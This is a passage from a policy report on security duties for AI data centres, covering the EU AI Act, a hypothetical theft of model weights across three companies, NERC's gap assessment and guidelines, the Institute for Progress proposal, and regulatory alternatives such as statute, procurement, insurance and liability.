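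Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its "physical infrastructure". The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this category. The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The Act set August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers.

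"Adequate" is open to interpretation, like the similar wording in Britain's Bill. Developers who sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice are asked to state which attackers their security should stop, which narrows the meaning a little. RAND's levels would be a natural way to describe those attackers.

Of these laws, the AI Act comes closest to regulating the data centre itself. If a developer places a model on the EU market, the Act's cybersecurity duty covers the infrastructure that holds the model, even in a rented data hall in Texas. But the Commission would have to enforce the duty against the developer, which would have to rely on its contracts with the cloud company and the landlord. The duty would not cover a model that its developer never placed on the EU market.

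### One theft, three companies

Suppose a landlord in Virginia owns a building and hires a contractor to maintain its cooling. A cloud operator owns the servers inside and runs their management network. A developer large enough to be covered by California's law rents the whole cluster to train an unreleased model. One of the cooling contractor's technicians, working for a foreign state, plugs a small device into the management network to steal the model. The table shows who could have stopped each stage of the theft and whether American law required them to.

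| Stage | Who could have stopped it | Existing duty |
|---|---|---|
| The technician enters the server hall alone | The landlord, by vetting and escorting contractors | No general federal duty; perhaps a term in the lease |
| The device connects to the management network | The cloud operator, by disabling unused ports | Its contract with the developer |
| The intruder exploits old firmware to take over a server | The cloud operator, by updating the firmware | Its contract with the developer |
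| The intruder uses a stolen account to read a checkpoint | The developer, by limiting and watching access | Its published framework under California law |
| Two terabytes leave the site over several days | Whoever runs the outgoing link | The developer's framework, if it covers outgoing data |

The data centre's landlord has the lightest legal obligations, although the theft began on its premises. The American Security Project found no federal requirement for background checks on people with access to AI data centres, except at centres that host federal systems. The CIP standards require such checks at important grid control centres, and also require visitors to be escorted.

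A Pentagon contract might change the cloud operator's position, but only if the department had acquired this model and written its section 1513 terms. If the same building were in Germany and met the size tests, the landlord and the cloud operator would each have duties under NIS2. The German authorities could then ask the landlord why the technician was alone, whereas in Virginia only the landlord's customers could ask.

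Even careful companies could miss the theft of a model, because each would hold only one clue. The landlord's door log might show that a technician stayed an hour longer than the job required. The cloud operator's records might show an unfamiliar device on the management network. The developer might see one of its own accounts reading a checkpoint at an unusual time. Each clue has an innocent explanation, and no American law requires the three companies to compare them.

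Guo and Tomlinson describe a related "trust dilemma" in which a model's users, its owner and the data centre's operator each need protection from the others. An operator that monitored every transfer closely enough to detect theft might also see the developer's secrets. Encrypting data while the chips process it can hide the weights from the operator, but it also hides some of what the operator would want to check if it became suspicious.

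If the developer discovered the theft, California would not require a report unless someone died or was injured. CISA's proposed incident rule would probably require one within 72 hours, but that rule is not in force. The cloud operator might have to tell the developer under their contract. The landlord would have to tell someone only if its lease required it. A caretaker who found the device behind a rack might unplug it without telling anyone.

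## Extending electricity-type security duties to large computing facilities

A landlord like the one in the Virginia theft has no general federal duty to secure its building controls. In March 2026, NERC's specialists on large loads concluded that such sites need mandatory security duties because an intruder could use them to disturb the grid. NERC has since published voluntary advice on security but left it out of its first binding standards for data centres.

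### What NERC's specialists found

NERC's *Assessment of Gaps in Existing Practices, Requirements, and Reliability Standards* (2026), a white paper by its Large Loads Working Group, compares the risks from data centres and other large loads with the rules already in force. It notes that no reliability standard requires a data centre to vet the staff who can control its load, or to prevent outsiders from taking control of that load. Some kinds of site may also lack a "design basis threat" assessment, which describes the attackers a site's defences must withstand.

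The group rated three security risks and judged whether companies already on the registry, mainly utilities, could deal with them.

| Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Can registered companies deal with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on a large load | High | Moderate | No |
| Physical attack on the site or its substation | Moderate or high | Moderate | No |
| Cyberattack on communications between the site and the utility | Low | Low | Yes |

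The high rating in the first row assumes that an intruder controls several sites. The group expected control of a single site to have a moderate effect. It also thought a serious attack unlikely and a minor one likely, and combined the two into a likelihood rating of "moderate". These ratings are the contributors' judgement, so they show that grid engineers take the risk seriously but add little to the thin evidence on how likely an attack is.

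The low rating for communications is harder to accept. The group bases it on data centres' existing security practices, but also warns in the same paper that older communication protocols may lack strong encryption and authentication. If grid operators gain the power to disconnect large sites remotely, a forged command could do as much harm as a break-in at the site.

In the group's view, utilities cannot close the gap alone because they cannot see how well a data centre protects itself. They could write security terms into their connection requirements, but they generally have no authority to fine a customer that performs badly, and the terms would differ between regions. The group therefore recommended that NERC register a new type of company with two security duties. The company would have to give the utility an assessment of the site's vulnerabilities and fix the problems found, and report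 security breaches to the utility in near real time.

These duties are much lighter than the CIP standards, but sharing the assessments with the utility creates a risk. A utility with 40 large customers would hold 40 lists of weaknesses, and an intruder who broke into the utility could steal them all. CIP-011 might not protect the lists, because it covers information about grid control systems, and a customer's chillers are not part of those systems. It would be safer for the site to keep the full assessment and send the utility a summary with proof of the repairs.

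### The voluntary controls

NERC's May 2026 guideline recommends considerably more. Its security chapter is addressed to both utilities and large-load companies, and it links most of its advice to an existing CIP standard.

| Subject | What NERC recommends | Related standard |
|---|---|---|
| Site and substation | Assess how serious a physical attack would be, and design the site to resist one | CIP-014 |
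| Networks | Separate operational technology from IT, encrypt and authenticate data exchange, and restrict remote access | CIP-005, CIP-007 |
| Suppliers | Check the security of companies that provide control systems, network devices and critical software | CIP-013 |
| Vulnerabilities | Carry out regular assessments and penetration tests, and coordinate patches | CIP-007 |
| Incidents | Write and test a response plan jointly with the utility, and keep backups | CIP-008 |

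The advice also calls for companies to train their staff, review their security every year and connect surveillance systems to the utility's security centre. It is stricter than the rules for utilities in recommending an attempted break-in, which no CIP standard requires, but it is looser in most other respects. It recommends patching systems but sets no deadline, and an auditor would struggle to judge whether remote-access controls were "strict" enough.

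NERC suggests making some of this enforceable through the connection agreement. For example, the agreement should contain the joint incident plan, and the parties should amend it when the site's security arrangements change. The utility could then enforce the data centre's commitments, subject to the limits on fines that the working group described.

### Why the first standards leave security out

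In *Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (April 2026), Taylor, the drafting team's chair, listed six subjects under discussion for the first phase: data sharing, connection requirements, studies, electrical protection and monitoring, commissioning, and communication with grid operators. "Critical Infrastructure Protection" appeared in a separate list headed "Phase 2 & Beyond?", along with ride-through and several other topics.

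NERC then invited comments on the project's scope. According to IFP, only ERCOT raised critical infrastructure protection directly, and it recommended leaving the subject for phase two. The drafting team replied in May but neither added security to the first phase nor promised to include it in the second.

This order is defensible because a security standard can apply only to registered companies, and NERC had only months to create the registration category. Those reasons explain why a security standard would be delayed, but they don't explain the lack of a commitment to one.

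As of early December 2026, NERC does not appear to have published a phase-two plan that includes security. The plan is due in March 2027. FERC has not told NERC which subjects it must cover and does not expect it to be comprehensive. Ride-through will probably come first, because a NERC presentation (2026) calls it a high priority and Henry reports that the large-load group is already drafting a request for a standard on how sites behave during disturbances.

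If FERC ordered a security standard as soon as it received the plan, and the standard took as long as CIP-015 did, the first duties would begin in late 2032. NERC could move faster, as it has with the first phase, but only if it treated security as equally urgent.

### The Institute for Progress proposal

The most detailed public proposal for closing the gap comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP). In comments to FERC, IFP (2025) asked for a new registration category, mandatory security standards, and faster grid connections for sites that met the standards. The drawback was that the faster connections would have depended largely on standards NERC had not yet written. IFP's 2026 version solves this with a list of interim controls.

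The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposal builds on the Energy Department's draft rule, which would have given faster connection studies to customers that agreed to reduce their demand when the grid was short of power. IFP would offer the faster studies only to sites that also secured their grid-facing systems. This offer could be valuable because Dominion has about 70 gigawatts of large-load requests waiting, nearly three times its record peak demand. IFP also cites a Duke University estimate that the US grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new load, with little expansion, if that load cut its yearly consumption by an average of 0.25 per cent. For a site that normally runs at full power, that is equivalent to shutting down for about 22 hours a year.

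In return, the site would have to accept at least nine controls:

- an inventory of grid-facing operational technology and its communication routes
- separation between office networks, AI computing and control systems
- authentication and encryption on control connections, where technically feasible
- multi-factor authentication, logging and strict limits for suppliers and other remote users
- procedures for managing vulnerabilities and patches in control systems
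- a formal process for changing protection settings, load-management software, backup generation or the use of the computers
- prompt notice to the grid operator of any cyber incident that could affect the site's load
- physical protection for the site's substations, relay panels, telecommunications and backup-power controls
- attestation by an outside assessor before the site receives power, and periodically afterwards

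These controls only roughly match the CIP standards, although IFP calls them equivalent. The list omits the background checks that CIP-004 requires at important grid control centres and the recovery plans in CIP-009. It also sets no deadlines for patching or removing a former employee's access. But it covers the main ways into the control systems, and a connection agreement could add the missing details.

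The other half of the proposal would make security duties permanent. FERC would order NERC to write CIP-type standards for registered computing sites by the end of 2026. The order would require the standards to cover grid-facing systems whose compromise could materially affect the grid. NERC would choose the thresholds and technical controls, and would have to answer at least four questions:

1. Which systems at a computing site matter to the grid's reliability?
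2. What minimum controls should apply to remote and supplier access, network separation, user identity, logging, patching and vulnerabilities?
3. When must the site tell grid operators about a cyber incident?
4. How should the security duties fit with those on modelling, commissioning, ride-through, electrical protection and operating instructions?

That deadline was probably unrealistic. NERC needed 17 months to produce CIP-015, which covered companies and equipment it already knew well.

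FERC adopted much of the procedure that IFP wanted but none of the security requirements. It chose six regional orders over a national rule because the regions had made different amounts of progress, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. Its July order to NERC used the legal power and the year-end deadline that IFP had proposed, but neither that order nor the conditions FERC discussed for PJM included a security duty.

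FERC could still ask grid operators for security terms as it reviews their new tariffs, or order a security standard when it receives NERC's plan in March.

### A 300 MW campus

Suppose a landlord owns a 300 MW campus connected to the grid at 230 kV. The landlord runs the substation, the cooling and diesel generators that can power the whole site. A cloud operator owns the servers and the network used to manage them. One AI developer rents all the servers and runs the software that schedules its training jobs. Assume that FERC approves the August registry criteria and that NERC turns IFP's nine controls into a standard for grid-facing systems.

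The site is far above the 50 MW threshold. The landlord must register as both owner and operator, but the cloud operator and the developer probably don't have to. The diesel generators don't change this, because NERC's generator rules generally exclude generators that only serve a customer's own site. If the landlord instead built gas turbines and exported a large amount of power, it would probably have to register as a generator too, and the turbine controls would come under the CIP standards for low-impact systems.

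| System | Who controls it | How it could change the site's load | Would the standard cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substation and protection settings | Landlord | By disconnecting the site | Yes |
| Generator and transfer controls | Landlord | By moving 300 MW to diesel power | Yes |
| Cooling controls | Landlord | By making servers overheat and shut down | Yes |
| Job-scheduling software | AI developer | By pausing or restarting thousands of chips | In principle, but the developer is not registered |
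| Server management network | Cloud operator | By switching servers off | In principle, but the cloud operator is not registered |
| Model store | AI developer | It could not | No |
| Customer records | Cloud operator or developer | They could not | No |

The job scheduler and the server management network can change the load within seconds, but both belong to companies with no duties to NERC. The landlord could use the lease to require its tenants to secure these systems, although a large AI developer might refuse to let a landlord inspect its software. A better definition of "operator" would include any company that can use software to switch a large amount of load. To define "large", NERC could use the 50 MW registration threshold or the 300 MW figure from its rule on emergency load-shedding systems, and this campus would just meet the 300 MW figure.

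Under the standard, the landlord would have to list the generator supplier's connection in its inventory, require multi-factor authentication when the supplier's engineer logs in, and record the session. The engineer would need approval before changing the voltage at which the site switches to diesel. An intruder who had only the engineer's password could not log in. If an intruder got in some other way, the landlord would have to warn the grid operator promptly.

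An outside assessor would check these controls before the site received power. A useful check would include trying to log in with only a password and to reach the generator controls from the office network. NERC's regional body could later audit the landlord's records. To check the scheduler, the assessor or the regional body would need evidence from the developer, which the landlord may have no right to demand unless the lease provides for it.

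The sanction also depends on whether the site has opened. Before it opens, the utility could refuse to connect it, which would mean about $8.6 million in lost revenue each day on the earlier assumptions. After it opens, NERC could penalise the landlord up to the statutory maximum, though the penalty would probably be much smaller, judging by past settlements. If the developer's scheduler was at fault, the landlord would have to try to recover the money under its lease.

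Electricity-type duties would not stop a thief who used a researcher's stolen account to copy the developer's model, and NERC would have no violation to penalise. Separating the networks would help a little, because someone who broke into the cooling controls could not easily reach the servers from there.

Securing this one campus would also benefit the grid only modestly. Suddenly losing 300 MW of load would raise the Eastern Interconnection's frequency by about 0.007 Hz, less than a tenth of the rise in July 2026. The standard would help much more if it stopped an intruder from reaching ten such campuses through the same generator supplier.

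### Cost, delay and repeated audits

Data centre companies could reasonably object to the cost of the controls, but delays would probably cost them more. For illustration, if the nine controls cost the 300 MW campus $10 million to install and $5 million a year to run, the five-year total would be $35 million, or about four days' revenue. If the outside assessment delayed the opening by four weeks, the campus would lose about $240 million.

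IFP replies that sites accepting the security conditions would be connected faster. A site that connected three months early would gain more than $770 million in revenue, many times the cost of the controls. Building security in from the start, as NERC's guideline recommends, would also let the assessor work during construction. But this arrangement depends on having enough assessors who understand both electrical controls and computing clusters. If there were only a few, sites would wait for an attestation instead of a connection study. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring the most important controls before a site opens and allowing some months to finish the others.

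Operators may also complain that a NERC audit would repeat their SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits. Accepting those reports as evidence for staff access and door locks would remove much of the overlap. It would save less work at a shared campus, where the landlord, the cloud operator and the developer may each have a report with a different scope, because someone would have to check that the reports fit together.

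### Sites that avoid the rules

A developer could avoid NERC's rules by staying off the grid, and the Institute for Progress (IFP) acknowledges that some already build their own power supply because connections take too long. Security costs alone are unlikely to drive that decision. At an illustrative $2,000 per kilowatt, 300 MW of gas turbines would cost $600 million, excluding the spare units an isolated site needs, while five years of security controls would cost $35 million. The wait for a connection is a much stronger reason to stay off the grid, and IFP cites a warning from Dominion that it could take up to seven years.

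A security duty that further delayed grid connections would therefore push developers off the grid, but pairing the duty with a faster connection might keep them on it. If a campus left, it would no longer help other customers cover the network's fixed costs.

The threat that developers would move abroad to avoid these duties is less convincing. The EU already imposes security duties on data centre companies, and Britain is about to. Some other countries may require less, but developers would have to weigh that against the risk of keeping valuable models where the American government is less able to protect them. For most projects, power supply would probably matter far more than the price of network security.

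The fast lane has a larger gap within the United States, because IFP's interim controls would apply only to sites that chose faster connections. A developer with poor security could avoid the controls by waiting for an ordinary connection. The controls would also not cover the data centres that dropped off the grid in July 2026, because they are already connected.

Starting with the fast lane makes some sense because its sites have agreed to cut their demand on request, so they will have controls for shedding load quickly, which an intruder could misuse. IFP expects NERC's standards to cover the other sites, but NERC has not scheduled any security standard for them. FERC could narrow the gap by asking every new large site for the cheapest controls, such as an inventory, multi-factor authentication and incident notices, and reserving the full list for the fast lane. It would have to show that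 reliable transmission service required these terms, which should be easiest for the incident notices.

### Whether NERC is the right author

NERC knows far more about grid equipment than about AI clusters, and its guideline reflects this. The security chapter lists several specialised types of grid equipment that need physical protection, but it doesn't mention the software that schedules training jobs or the network that can switch off thousands of servers. The gap paper notes that attackers may manipulate a data centre's workloads, but it doesn't explain which systems they would use or how an operator should protect those systems.

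NERC's drafting team for computational loads set up an advisory group of outside experts, and data centre companies can comment and vote on standards. But most of these experts work for the companies the standard would bind. They might know exactly which scheduler accounts are dangerous and still prefer a standard that didn't cover those accounts. FERC could guard against this by specifying the required outcome and letting engineers decide how to achieve it. For example, it could require that no single stolen account be able to switch off 300 MW.

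Keeping NERC's task narrow would also help. NERC can regulate how quickly a campus can drop its load without understanding how a model learns. NIST and the developers are better placed to write rules for checkpoints and model weights.

Attackers' speed is a harder problem. IFP describes Anthropic engineers without formal security training who asked Claude Mythos Preview to look for serious software flaws overnight and had working attacks by morning. If NERC copied CIP-007's two 35-day patching deadlines for data centres, a site could comply and still be vulnerable to a known flaw for ten weeks.

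Some controls become outdated more slowly than others. Multi-factor authentication, separate networks and a record of every connection all limit what an intruder can do with a newly discovered flaw, even if nobody knew of the flaw in advance. A standard could require those controls permanently and set patching deadlines according to the danger each flaw poses, with a few days for one that attackers are already using and longer for a minor one. Even a standard that is slow to be updated would improve security at a site that allows remote access to its generators with only a password. It would be harmful only if companies treated compliance as a reason to stop looking for new threats.

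### Alternatives to NERC standards

Other approaches could reach companies and harms that a NERC standard would miss, though each has gaps of its own.

| Approach | Whom it could bind | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal statute | Any company that Congress chooses | Could cover models and off-grid sites | Needs agreement in Congress |
| Procurement conditions | Government contractors | Can use contracts that already exist | Misses companies that do no government work |
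| Insurance | Companies that buy cover, or all sites if the law requires it | Insurers have a financial reason to check security | Little data on severe attacks |
| Liability | Companies that cause harm | Leaves the choice of controls to the company | Harm and fault are hard to prove |

Of these options, only a separate statute could bind every company at the 300 MW campus. Congress could make the landlord responsible for the building, the cloud operator for the servers and the developer for the model weights, whether or not the site used the grid. It could also require the three to share warnings, which would help them connect separate clues to a theft like the one in Virginia. The agency in charge would need expertise that no single regulator now has. The statute could also lapse, as the chemical-security programme did despite its popularity.

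Congress might find it easier to pass a smaller amendment that extends section 215 to any company that can remotely switch a large amount of load, even if the company owns no part of the site. This would cover the cloud operator and the developer and settle much of the argument over the word "user", but it would not address model theft.

Procurement conditions could work sooner for companies that already sell to the government. The Pentagon's planned AI security framework will cover systems the department acquires, but an agency could also refuse to buy from a developer that did not protect its unreleased models. A developer with plenty of private customers might reject that condition. At the 300 MW campus, the developer would also have to pass the terms down through the cloud operator to the landlord.

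Insurers already ask many customers to use multi-factor authentication, and could ask for it on cooling and generator controls too. But they are mainly concerned with the claims they might have to pay. An ordinary policy on the campus would cover the owner's damaged equipment and lost income, so the insurer would have little interest in a ten-minute switch to diesel that harmed only the grid. Insurers also try to avoid covering the worst cases. Since 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its members' stand-alone cyber policies to exclude the most severe losses from state-backed attacks.

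A law could require large sites to carry liability insurance for harm to others, as nuclear power plants do in the United States. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect the sites' grid-facing systems. But they would find it hard to set premiums without past cases, and a cautious insurer might charge well-run and badly run sites about the same.

Under a system of liability without compulsory insurance, a factory that lost a day's production in a blackout might recover nothing from the data centre that caused it, because American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. If a claim could proceed, the landlord, the cloud operator and the developer would probably blame one another, and they would hold the evidence in their own logs.

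A fixed charge for sudden load loss would avoid most of these disputes, because the grid operator's meters would show how much load each site had dropped. At an illustrative $1,000 per megawatt, the July 2026 event would have cost the data centres involved about $3.8 million. The charge would apply whether a lightning strike or an intruder caused the loss, and operators could decide how to prevent it. It would work best for ordinary faults, which every site faces several times a year. A site with careless security could pay nothing for years, until an intruder caused a load loss there.
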